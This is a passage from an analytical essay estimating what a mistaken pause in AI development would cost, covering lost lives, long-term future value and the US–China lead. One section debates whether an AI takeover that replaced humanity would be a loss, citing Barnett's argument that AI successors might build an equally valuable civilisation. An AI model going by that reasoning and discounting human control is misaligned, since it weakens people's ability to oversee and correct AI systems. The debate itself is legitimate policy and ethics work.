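The observed death rate does not fit the formula for the smaller gain, because a constant risk of death that gives people 60 more years is higher than the risk they face today. A direct count works better. If each person who dies during the delay would have gained 20 years, the average loss is 0.75 percent of 20 years, or about eight weeks.

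The next table shows the loss from a one-year delay, with the discounting and quality settings from Bostrom's models. The last column gives the loss at the observed death rate multiplied by 8.3 billion people.

| What AI would have brought | Loss per person, death risk of 1 in 40 | Loss per person, observed death rate | World total, observed death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 more years on average | 34 years | 9.5 years | 79 billion years |
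| The same, discounted at 3 percent | 0.77 years | 0.22 years | 1.8 billion years |
| The same, discounted, with life twice as good | 2.5 years | 1.4 years | 12 billion years |
| 20 extra years, not discounted | 0.49 years | 0.15 years | 1.2 billion years |

Discounting cuts the loss by a factor of more than 40, because at a 3 percent discount rate a life of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years today. Discounted estimates are therefore similar whether AI would have ended ageing or added two decades of life, while undiscounted estimates for the two cases differ by a factor of about 60.

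In the third row, about one of the 1.4 years comes from the better life that all 8.3 billion people miss during the delay, whether or not they die. Much of that better life would come from higher incomes, so an estimate that already includes lost growth should use the second row to avoid counting those incomes twice.

The prices from the previous section do not apply well here. At the US health department's central value of $14.1 million per death, 62 million deaths come to $874 trillion. People could not collectively pay that, because it is several times what the whole world produces in a year.

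Bostrom's conclusion that delays should usually be short when the danger is real also depends partly on assuming too high a death rate. With a starting risk of 20 percent and a tenth of it removed each year, his formula gives a best delay of eight months. At the observed death rate, it gives about 11 years, or closer to ten if the rate rises as people now alive grow older.

### A pause just before deployment

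In his more detailed models, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until superintelligence is ready and pausing briefly before its release. During the pause, researchers could test the actual system and use its abilities in their safety work, so he expects risk to fall fastest in the first months. In one set of scenarios, research lowers risk by 70 percent a year for about 3.6 months and by 25 percent a year for the following year. The best pause often ends when one of these periods does, after 3.6 months or 1.3 years.

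If the alarm was false, pausing once the system is finished does more harm for each month of pause than pausing earlier. It delays the system's release by the full length of the pause, while a lab that pauses earlier can use growing compute to catch up. If the system would have prevented nearly all deaths, and deaths would otherwise continue at today's rate, a 3.6-month delay would result in about 19 million additional deaths, and a 1.3-year delay in about 81 million.

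Tests can shorten such a pause. Bostrom models a regulator who starts out thinking that a risk of 1 percent is as likely as one of 99 percent, with five other levels in between. The chance that a system fails each test equals its current risk. A harmless system would pass every time, and the regulator would release it early after repeated passes. When a system's starting risk is not high, a regulator following the best policy usually releases it within a year or two. But tests only shorten the pause if the regulator acts on the results, rather than treating every pass as a reason for another test.

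### Age and priority to the worse off

The loss averages 9.5 years but varies widely between people. At 2019 death rates, a 25-year-old American man had a 4.3 percent chance of dying before 45, or about 0.22 percent a year. If a 1,400-year life is delayed by one year, he loses about two years of expected life. Someone with a yearly death risk of 6 percent, roughly that of an 80-year-old American man, loses about 83 years.

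Many ethical theories give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this weighting shortens the best delay, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a risky launch and are less able to wait for a safer one. If the alarm is false, the launch carries no risk, so only the second reason applies. That reason still makes the pause more harmful under these theories, since most of the people who die during it are among the worse off.

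Bostrom finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live on average than people in rich countries, which leaves them less able to wait. Life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest, and their younger populations only partly offset this.

How much weight an old person should get depends on whether people are worse off for having few years left, which favors the old, or for having lived few years so far, which favors the young. Bostrom rejects the second view with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and there is only one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely for having lived less.

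Bostrom prefers to compare people's total lifespans, which gives the two patients equal claims. In rich countries, this measure also gives older people somewhat more weight than the young on average, because people around 80 have the shortest expected lifespans of any age group, while children can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress. In poor countries, where many infants die, Bostrom thinks it is unclear whether the old or the young get more weight.

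Age may also affect how long a mistaken pause lasts. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to wait, each successive group may prefer a little more delay when the pause is due to end. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but worries more about it where a single body controls the timing.

### Whether seventy years is enough

Some people hold what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and loses little by dying. This view greatly reduces the estimated loss from a mistaken pause, because it gives little weight to the deaths of old people and to most of the years in a 1,400-year life. If half of the 62 million people who die in a year are under 70, and each would have had 25 more years before reaching that age, the loss is 775 million years of life, about a hundredth of the 79 billion in the table.

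The view matters more when the danger is real, because the young could lose years they would otherwise have had, while the old have few left to lose. Bostrom finds that adopting the view would considerably lengthen the best delay. If the alarm is false, the young don't face that danger, and the remaining loss falls on people who die before 70 and on everyone who misses a better quality of life.

Bostrom replies that people confuse age with what usually comes with it, such as illness, loneliness and the deaths of friends. Medicine that restored health would remove many of the reasons for thinking that 70 years is enough. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who made decisions on their behalf underestimated how much the patients wanted to live.

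The study is good evidence against treating the years after 70 as worthless, but it is much weaker evidence about the years after 170, because the patients were choosing among months they could easily imagine. Nobody has lived long enough to show whether people would value a fifth century of life as much as a ninth decade. An estimator could reasonably count the first few added decades in full and show separately how much of the total comes from the centuries after them.

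### Objections to counting only the living

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and mostly considers their well-being, not their preferences. He thinks most people would reject even a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and finds no mention of consent in Bostrom's paper.

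Bostrom has said he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, only as one part of a more complicated ethics that is worth examining by itself. Häggström anticipated that defence and calls it a "deniability clause", because readers may still take the paper as advice. His complaint has some force, because the paper's surgery comparison leaves out that a failed operation kills one patient, who agreed to it, while a failed launch would kill everyone and prevent all later generations.

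These objections matter less, though, when estimating the harm of a mistaken pause, because they concern the risk that a launch might kill people. Seeking consent even adds to that harm, because asking most of the world takes time, and if AI would have been safe, people die during the consultation as they do during any other delay.

Häggström's remark about preferences suggests that people may not value very long lives much. Someone with 40 years left who refuses a 1 percent risk of death to live 1,000 years seems to value the extra centuries at less than five months of ordinary life. On that valuation, nearly all of the 79 billion years would be removed from the estimate. But the refusal is hard to interpret because the risk in Häggström's question is that everyone dies, and a person might reject it for their children's sake while still wanting the centuries for themselves. A question about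 a drug that endangered only the person taking it would be a better test.

Other critics point out that some people do not want a radically longer life, for religious reasons or because they dislike the idea of a transformed world. These people would lose little if a pause delayed life-extending treatment. If a quarter of people would refuse the treatment, the loss from missing it falls by about a quarter, assuming that those who refuse are as old and as ill as everyone else.

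Permanently unequal access would also lower the total. One reader of Bostrom's paper asks what happens if only 3,000 billionaires get the treatment. Average remaining life would then rise from 40 years to just 40.0005, so delaying the treatment would cause almost no loss worldwide. Slow access would not lower the total in this way. If a poor country would have received the treatment ten years after a rich one, and the pause moves both dates back by a year, people in both countries wait a year longer.

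### Care for family and the future

Jan Kulveit, another critic of Bostrom's paper, notes that people also want their children to live happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives, but he expects its effects to roughly cancel out, because grandparents might favour a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, who have time to wait, while grandchildren might favour an earlier one for their grandparents.

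If the alarm is false, concern for grandparents and concern for grandchildren both add to the loss from a pause, because a safe launch would benefit both. Deaths during the delay also leave families grieving, and a count of life years omits that grief.

Concern for later generations has a larger effect on how long people should wait when the danger may be real. A reader reran Bostrom's first timing model, assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of the future. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the delay rose from eight months to 11 years, and life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008.

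The loss of a tenth already accounts for the benefit of a safer launch. If the alarm was false, people gain no safety, and the same wait reduces their life expectancy by 22 percent, from about 1,377 years to 1,073. Both losses assume the death risk of 1 in 40 and would be smaller at observed death rates.

Bostrom also considers whether medicine might improve without superintelligence. He calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year wait would carry about the same risk of death as a wait of less than ten years does now. A critic objects that he never estimates how likely this is. Bostrom replies that progress on longevity has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. Any such progress would reduce the number of deaths during a mistaken pause.

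### Harm or lost benefit

People who agree on the number of deaths still disagree about how to describe them. Some opponents of a pause say it would kill people, and compare a government that blocks AI research to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head while the patient dies. Their critics answer that the disease kills the patient. They point out that people sue a factory whose chemicals gave them cancer, but not a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure.

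The surgeon comparison works best for a treatment that already exists. If a halt to deployment takes away a tool that doctors are using to treat patients, identifiable people lose care they were about to receive. A halt to training is closer to the scientist's retirement, because the cure does not exist yet and nobody can tell which patients it would have saved. But the scientist chooses to retire, and many people think it is morally different for a government to force others to stop.

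A decision-maker may weigh the deaths differently depending on whether they are described as caused by the pause or as not prevented. Someone who thinks that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one might accept a pause that fails to prevent a million deaths, but not a policy that directly kills a million people. The estimate can be neutral between these descriptions if it counts how many more people die because the pause delayed a treatment. That number is the same whether a company or a government delays a given cure by a month, even if only the government forced anyone to stop.

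## How the total changes when future people are counted

Under the previous section's most generous assumptions, people now alive lose 79 billion years of life if AI is delayed by one year. On the impersonal view, which also counts possible future people, the loss can be a trillion times larger, but it is a far smaller share of what is at stake.

### Possible lives lost per second

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. If an average star could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay forgoes 10²³ lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is more than ten trillion lives per second.

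Bostrom's main estimate is less cautious because it counts simulated minds instead of biological people. A planet-sized computer powered by a star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10²⁵ minds per star, or 10³⁸ across the supercluster. The loss is then about 10²⁹ lives per second of delay. Bostrom also cites an estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives per century, but does not rely on it because no known technology comes close to what it requires.

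Treating these numbers as a loss requires assuming that the lives would be worth living and that a life counts as much in a crowded future as in an empty one. Applying them to a pause also requires assuming that delaying AI by a year now would delay the start of settlement by a year, even though settlement may be centuries away.

### Why safety still outranks speed

Bostrom estimates that delay loses trillions of lives per second, but he concludes that reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential) matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause lasts years or decades. He calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The figure fits a future that lasts a billion years, since 1 percent of a billion is 10 million.

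The rule also works backwards:

> 10 million years of delay = 0.01 of the future
>
> 1 year of delay = 0.01 / 10,000,000 = one billionth of the future

On this view, avoiding a one-year delay is not worth even a two-in-a-billion increase in the risk of extinction.

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, reaches a similar figure by considering a different loss, the galaxies that move permanently out of reach as space expands. The region a spacecraft could still reach has a radius of about 16.5 billion light years and shrinks by roughly one light year a year. Its volume therefore falls by about 3 parts in 16.5 billion each year, close to Ord's figure of one part in five billion. Adding this to the lost time raises the total loss from a year's delay to about 1.2 billionths of the future.

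The table uses the cautious estimate of 10²³ people and a future of a billion years, and counts only lost time.

| Delay to settlement | Possible lives forfeited | Share of the future |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 months | 4 × 10²⁰ | 1 in 2.3 billion |
| 1 year | 10²¹ | 1 in 1 billion |
| 50 years | 5 × 10²² | 1 in 20 million |
| Settlement never happens | 10³⁰ | All of it |

Each column is misleading without the other. The number of lives alone makes a one-second delay look over a thousand times worse than the death of everyone now alive. An opponent of pausing who compares the 10²¹ lives forfeited by a pause with the eight billion people extinction would kill has counted future people for the pause but not for extinction, which would also forfeit 10³⁰ future lives.

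The share, by contrast, can make the cost of a delay look too small. One billionth sounds negligible, yet the same delay could mean millions of deaths among people now alive. The share also depends on a guess about how long the future will last. Ord shows in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that the absolute cost of a delay does not grow with the length of the future, so the share is larger when the future is shorter. If humanity lasts a million years, like a typical species, the share for a one-year delay is about a millionth.

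The phrase "astronomical waste" adds to the confusion. Bostrom coined it for the loss from delay, but the reference entry *Astronomical waste* notes that later writers usually mean the loss from never expanding. In the table, that loss is a billion times larger than the loss from a one-year delay.

### How humanity ends, and what else could end it

Whether a delay causes a loss in the long run depends on what eventually ends humanity. If the end comes on a fixed date, such as when the sun burns out, a one-year delay replaces a year at humanity's final level of welfare with a year at today's. If the final level is ten times today's, the loss equals nine years at today's level. But if humanity's own progress brings about its end, for example through an invention that kills everyone, the delay also postpones the end by a year, so humanity gains a year at today's level and loses nothing.

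Ord calculates in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that if the final years are ten times as good as the present, faster progress is worthwhile on average as long as the chance of a fixed end is above 10 percent. A mistaken pause reduces long-run value under the same condition, because a false alarm means only that this particular AI was safe, and a later invention may not be. Ord's calculation also assumes that all progress speeds up or slows down together, whereas a pause on AI would hold back some technologies more than others.

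A delay may also expose civilisation to other dangers for longer. Carlsmith puts that risk at roughly 0.1 percent a year, a million times the one-billionth figure for lost time. Natural dangers alone could matter more than lost time. Ord infers from the fossil record that they carry less than a 1-in-1,000 risk of extinction per century, or 1 in 100,000 per year, and that upper limit is still 10,000 times the figure for lost time. A pause adds this exposure only to the extent that AI would have removed the danger. An estimate for the impersonal view should therefore list lost time and added exposure separately, because the second could be much larger and rests on different evidence.

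### Whether to count effects a billion years away

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, objects that people do not make other decisions by estimating effects on the distant future. Almost nobody would accept a devastating war because a calculation showed benefits over the next billion years. Housing researchers have plenty of data and still disagree about what a policy will do in twenty or thirty years. Barnett therefore judges AI policy by the effects he thinks people can predict, mainly better medicine and higher incomes for people alive today.

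He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. If the reduction he requires is proportional to the length of the delay, he requires between 0.1 and 10 percentage points per year. Even the low end is a million times Bostrom's figure. The range includes 0.75 percent, the share of people who die each year, as one would expect from someone who counts mainly the living.

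The best answer to Barnett is that the long-term effect of extinction is unusually easy to predict in one respect, because extinction is permanent. A forecast of housing policy, by contrast, has to account for millions of later decisions that might undo the effect. Charlie_Guthmann, commenting on Barnett's post, adds that some broad outcomes are foreseeable even when the details are not. Someone watching five million years ago could have guessed that the rise of humans would be bad for chimpanzees.

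That answer supports pausing when the danger is real, but it doesn't support the astronomical cost of a mistaken pause, because in that case there was no extinction to foresee. The figure of 10²¹ lives depends on the kind of forecast Barnett distrusts, that people will settle the galaxies and that a pause in the 2020s will delay them by a year. Anyone persuaded by his objection should drop the trillions of lives lost per second of delay along with the astronomical benefits of caution. The remaining costs of a mistaken pause are the lost output, late treatments and deaths described in earlier sections.

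### If AI systems would have valuable lives

Barnett also replies that an asteroid might leave a dead planet, but if AI destroyed humanity, the AI systems would still exist and could build a civilisation that settles the galaxies. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. In 2025 he had argued that the usual case for delay therefore depends on a preference for the human species, which utilitarians should not share because they count welfare equally whoever has it. If AI lives are worth as much as human ones, preventing a takeover saves the eight billion people now alive but adds little to the far future. The deaths during a delay are then a large loss by comparison, even for a utilitarian.

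In the comments, Denkenberger replies that this argument works only if a future run by AI would be almost exactly as good as one run by humans. By the billion-year rule, even a 1 percent difference in value is worth 10 million years of delay. Barnett answers that humans will probably lose control eventually, so preventing a takeover would delay that only a little. Denkenberger responds that the stakes are astronomical whether the chance of eventually losing control is 99 percent or 99.9999999 percent.

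If the chance that humans will lose control is 99 percent, the remaining 1 percent chance of lasting human control is worth up to 10 million years of delay. If it is 99.9999999 percent, the remaining chance is one in a billion, which is worth at most one year. Barnett's reply therefore holds only if it is nearly certain that humans will lose control or that losing it makes no difference, and he offers no evidence for either.

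Other commenters doubt that there would be a successor civilisation. Dylan Richardson suggests that AI systems might have only brief flashes of experience, or might mostly suffer. Toby Tremlett points out that people could use AI to make a biological weapon that killed everyone before AI could keep the power stations running.

In a false alarm, humans would have kept control with or without the pause, so the question of AI replacing them does not arise. The welfare of AI systems still affects the cost, because the pause postpones their lives too. Counting simulated minds raises Bostrom's estimate of the loss from a one-year delay from 10²¹ lives to 10³⁶, but each loss is still a billionth of the corresponding future total. In the nearer term, *AI Wellbeing* (2025) raises the prospect of a world with millions of AI agents. A pause would lose some of the good in their lives if those lives were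 good, or prevent some suffering if they were bad.

The paper argues that we may never be certain whether AI systems have welfare, and that even a modest chance that they do matters morally. In its main example, pressing a button earns someone ten dollars but has a 10 percent chance of torturing a real person, so pressing it would plainly be wrong. The example is a good reason to treat existing AI systems carefully, but a much weaker reason to create new ones sooner, because a mind that does not exist yet is not being tortured.

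Concern for the welfare of AI systems could cause a mistaken pause. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) notes that if AI is not sentient, limiting its development for its own sake could deprive a great many other beings of the benefits.

### Combining the two views

Many people are unsure whether to count possible future people. Suppose someone gives the person-affecting view a 90 percent chance of being right and the impersonal view 10 percent. The table compares the two views for a one-year delay, using Bostrom's 1,400-year lives for people now alive and the cautious estimate for the future.

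| | Person-affecting view | Impersonal view |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life lost to the delay | 7.9 × 10¹⁰ | 10²³ |
| Years of life that extinction would cost | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 10³² |
| Delay as a share of extinction | 0.68 percent | 1 in 1 billion |

One method is to average the years of life lost under each view, weighted by the chance that the view is right. The average loss is then about 10²² years from the delay and 10³¹ from extinction, so avoiding the delay would justify about a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction. The person-affecting view has almost no influence on this result, even though it is given a 90 percent chance of being right. Lowering the chance of the impersonal view to one in a billion would barely change the result.

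Another method is to average the shares in the last row, which gives 0.61 percent, nearly all of it from the person-affecting view. A person who switched to this method without changing their beliefs would accept a risk six million times larger to avoid the same delay.

Neither method is clearly right. Averaging years assumes that a year of life is the same unit in both theories, so the theory with the larger numbers determines the result. Averaging shares prevents that, but it assumes that the two theories have equal amounts at stake, which is false on the impersonal view.

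A third approach is to act on whichever view seems likelier. This gives 0.68 percent, but the figure would drop to one in a billion as soon as the impersonal view became more than 50 percent likely. A fourth is to imagine a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to its chance of being right. The impersonal delegates care intensely about extinction and hardly at all about a wasted year, so they might accept short pauses in return for strong safety tests before any launch. Their agreement with the other delegates would depend on the bargaining rules and on what else they could trade. An estimator should give a decision-maker both losses separately, because any single combined figure mostly reflects the method used to combine them.

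### Changes that last

The one-in-a-billion rule covers lost time but not permanent changes to how good the future is, and the loss from such changes grows with the length of the future. If a pause has a 1-in-10,000 chance of leaving behind a form of government that makes all later life 1 percent worse, the expected loss is a millionth of the future, the same as from a 1,000-year delay.

Bostrom's 2026 paper lists several ways this might happen. A state that enforces a pause may build a system of control that pushes society towards totalitarianism. If the rules exempt national security, AI work may move to the military, with less democratic oversight and a higher risk of a coup. He is least worried about a leading company that slows down on its own, because this needs no enforcement. Power could also shift permanently if a rival state took the lead. A pause prompted by a false alarm could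 have any of these effects as easily as one prompted by a real danger.

The expected loss from a very long pause is also much larger if the pause could become permanent. On the impersonal view, the earlier example's 5 percent chance of a fifty-year delay is an expected loss of only one part in 400 million of the future. A 5 percent chance that humanity never develops the technology is an expected loss equal to 50 million years of delay. Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) raised the risk of permanence about a moratorium on creating digital minds.

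Lasting effects can also favour a pause. *Better Futures*, a series from the research organisation Forethought, lists slowing the intelligence explosion as one way to keep humanity's options open, alongside preventing autocracy after advanced AI arrives. If an unnecessary pause gave countries time to agree on limits to concentrated power, the benefit could outweigh everything lost through the delay.

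Ord tests such claims by asking whether the change would have happened anyway, or whether later generations would reverse it. A bad government that blocks all progress for 300 years and then falls causes about 300 years of delay, which is trivial on this scale, however terrible for the people living under it. Barnett asks supporters of a pause to show an effect that is both permanent and predictable, and opponents who warn of permanent tyranny should meet the same standard. Until someone does, the impersonal cost of a mistaken pause could be positive or negative.

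## Ground lost to rival states

The losses in the earlier sections would arise even if every country paused together, but a country that pauses alone also loses ground to rivals that keep working. Estimating this loss requires three numbers: how many months the leading country's best AI is ahead of its closest rival's, how long the rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped, and how much harm falling behind would do. There are many measurements of the lead, but catch-up times come from judgment and models, and estimates of the harm are mostly guesswork. In nearly all of this work, the leader is the United States and the rival is China.

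### How far ahead the United States is

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about 4 to 8 months, and measurements broadly agree. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores on many tests, shows that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap might reach nine months. One reason is a crackdown on distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers.

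Test scores are harder to interpret. In October, the state-run newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. In December, the Chinese business site Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that the best Chinese model had gone from 4 points behind the best American one in January to 18 points behind on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Part of the change came from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex tasks.

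An estimator needs to know the lead in months, but index points are hard to convert into months. Huxiu reports that the best American score rose 7 points in a little over a month. At that pace, 18 points is about three months of progress, so a gap can widen in points without the lead getting longer. Epoch AI's own figures have the same problem. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by four months, or 8 index points, since January 2026. At the frontier's long-run pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months, not four.

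The lag between Chinese and US models is hard to measure, partly because companies release models in jumps. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three methods: comparing a trailing model with the nearest frontier model above it, comparing it with the nearest one below it, or fitting smooth lines through both countries' results. The first two err in opposite directions, so scaling01 prefers the fitted lines. All three miss unreleased models. A range of 4 to 8 months is about as precise as the evidence allows.

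The American lead in compute is much larger. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share of capacity at 77 percent and China's at 12 percent, or about 6 to 1. Forethought's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) put the ratio at 9 to 1 by October 2026. Spending plans suggest that the gap will last. Chan told Congress in April that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion over three years, while four American companies planned to invest $650 billion in 2026 alone. A halt to research would not directly reduce this lead, as long as investors kept paying for chips.

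### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, which is longer than the American lead. Much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. During a halt, Chinese companies would have less and less to copy.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this reasoning into a model. The rival advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader:

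> Rival's monthly progress = own research + *δ* × capability gap

Here *δ* (delta) is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. When the leader halts, the rival's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, while diffusion closes a fixed share of what is left and so fades as the rival gets closer. If research speed is constant, the rival draws level after:

> Catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

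The ratio *u* is the rival's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. For a rival six months behind to take 12 months to catch up, *u* must be about 3.9, so diffusion supplies 80 percent of its progress. In Gan's full model, where AI speeds up research, the share is 81 percent. Diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month, and the leader can pause for at most 12.0 months without falling behind.

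Gan took the AI Futures Project's figure of a year as an input, so the model does not confirm it. The model shows how much China would have to depend on copying for the figure to hold. Nobody has measured that dependence, and the catch-up time is sensitive to it. Gan finds that the rival would catch up in 7.6 months if diffusion supplied 41 percent of its initial progress instead of 81 percent, and in six months with no diffusion.

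Parrack's figures suggest a more self-reliant rival than Gan's do. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The Chinese lab would work at 53 percent of the American pace, compared with 13 percent for the rival in Gan's model working on its own. If the rival works at 53 percent, Gan's equations give a catch-up time of about seven months.

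The catch-up time also depends on the length of the lead. If the rival's research speed and *δ* stay the same, the simple formula gives about 10 months for a 4-month lead and 14 months for an 8-month lead. A fair range is therefore roughly 7 to 14 months, with the AI Futures Project's figure of one year towards the upper end.

### Pauses of 3, 9 and 15 months

Gan's equations also give results for pauses of other lengths. In the table, the United States is assumed to return to full speed after each pause, using all the compute that arrived during it.

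| Length of the pause | Gap when it ends | Time at full speed to restore the original gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | United States ahead by 66 percent of the original gap | 2.2 months |
| 9 months | United States ahead by 18 percent | 2.7 months |
| 15 months | China ahead by 18 percent | 2.5 months |

China closes a third of the gap in the first three months, because copying is fastest while the gap is wide. The United States stays ahead until month 12, so pauses of 3 and 9 months do no harm if all that matters is which country is ahead, and the loss appears suddenly at a year. If the size of the gap matters, the early months do the most harm.

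Crossing the threshold does little damage in this version of the model. After a 15-month pause, the United States would pass China again within two weeks of resuming. Gan reports that even after a 36-month pause, the United States would finish the takeoff first, in month 39.6. But these results depend on China doing very little research of its own. If China worked at 53 percent of the American pace, the same 15-month pause would put China ahead by about twice the original gap, and China would stay ahead for about 14 months. These calculations leave out copying from Chinese companies, which would help American companies recover.

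If an estimator is unsure where the threshold lies, the expected loss rises gradually with the length of the pause instead of all at once. Suppose the catch-up time is equally likely to be anywhere from 6 to 18 months. The chance of falling behind is then zero for a 3-month pause, 25 percent for 9 months and 75 percent for 15 months. If falling behind would cost $2 trillion, an invented figure, the expected losses are zero, $0.5 trillion and $1.5 trillion. Between months 6 and 18, each further month of pause adds about $170 billion.

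A government can also end a pause early. The AI Futures Project's case for pausing alone relies on this option. In Lifland's plan, the United States would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown by both countries. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. This plan keeps the strategic loss small if the government can tell how close China is. Given the uncertainties above, the government would have to let companies resume well before month 12 to be safe.

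A slowdown is also much less risky than a halt. In Gan's model, a leader that keeps about 0.9 percent of its compute in capability research never falls behind, though its lead becomes very thin. A leader would lose even less ground from safety rules. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of one to two years, and that the rules then under discussion would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training. The compute advantage would fall from 10 times to about 9.8, which by his conversion would shorten the lead by three to six days.

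Alexander compares this with selling advanced chips to China, which he says would cut the American advantage to about twofold. By the same conversion, that is a loss of 8 to 17 months. He argues that people who oppose safety rules to protect the lead should care far more about chip sales. The arithmetic is sound for rules of this kind, but it does not cover a halt to research, which would lose time directly.

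### Security during a pause

A lead matters little if a rival can steal it. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China could take most of it by copying models or algorithms, and notes that the leading labs are not on track to protect themselves against attacks by a state. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that if companies raced ahead with weak security, China might get superhuman AI right after they did, so slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most.

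Gan's model supports making security a priority. Halving the rate of diffusion extends the longest safe pause from 12.0 to 15.2 months, while cutting the rival's own research speed by a quarter extends it only to 13.5 months. When subtracting the benefits of a mistaken pause, an estimator should count only security work that companies would not have done anyway.

Parrack also argues that slowing down might not set the United States back much overall, because accidents cause delays too. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Even if an alarm about catastrophe proved false, a pause that prevented some of these smaller accidents would recover part of the time lost.

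### When both countries pause

If both countries stop, the gap between them stays the same unless one cheats. Because compute keeps accumulating during a pause, a secret programme would move faster the later it started. Gan calculates that China would catch up with the United States in 12 months if it cheated from the first day, in 8.6 months if it began a year into the pause, and in 5.7 months if it began after two years. The United States would have that long to discover the programme and restart its own research.

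Gan then asks how long two governments would keep to such an agreement. They need enough inspection to make cheating unattractive, but neither will pay more for inspection than it gains from cooperating. With illustrative values for those gains, the agreement can last 18.9 months. The agreement can last 31.8 months if inspection costs half as much, but the governments never agree if inspection costs twice as much. More evenly matched countries have less time to respond. A rival six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months.

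In this model, most of each government's gain from cooperating comes from a lower risk of catastrophe. If both learn that the alarm was false, the risk in Gan's payoffs falls to zero, which cuts each country's gain from cooperating by 60 percent and more than triples the inspection needed to deter cheating. Neither government would fund that much inspection, so the agreement would collapse. This is mostly a good outcome when the pause is a mistake, because the pause ends. But if only one government realises the mistake, it has a strong reason to cheat while the other still holds back, and the other then loses as much as if it had paused alone.

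China may also want something in return for stopping. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, as freezing the gap would. If the United States had to give up part of its lead to get China to sign, that would be a strategic cost of the mutual pause.

### What falling behind would cost

The numbers people assign to a month of lead are assumptions. In Gan's agreement game, a country values controlling the outcome four times as much as surviving without control. Gan says that no evidence guides either value. The rest of the debate is about what a rival would do with better AI, and people disagree even on whether a lead is worth having.

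Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", a line Lifland quotes. His company, Anthropic, describes two scenarios for 2028. In the bad one, China is close to the United States or ahead of it, and authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI and use the best models for automated repression on a large scale. This argument concerns the whole world's welfare, so it can justify including the loss in a worldwide estimate.

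In 2024, Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* predicted that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. On this view, falling behind even briefly could be a permanent loss. But the prediction is about superintelligence and is little help in judging a six-month difference between two chatbots or coding assistants.

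Parrack thinks a research lead of a few months matters much less than the United States' advantage in compute. Even if the two countries had equally good AI, the United States could run about nine times as much of it, for the economy or defence. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for other uses. That advantage makes it look tolerable for China to catch up, but it is less reassuring if China moves ahead, because many copies of a weaker model may be unable to do what one stronger model can.

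*Please Don't Win the AI Race*, a forum post, argues that an American lead in AI is itself dangerous. Even assuming that American superintelligence would stay under control and in the right hands, it concludes that pushing to win would end in catastrophe for Americans. It asks readers to imagine China ahead by an unknown margin. If Americans would find that intolerable, China might feel the same about an American lead and respond with sabotage or war. In that case, a pause that narrowed the gap would make Americans safer, and the strategic term in the cost estimate would be a benefit.

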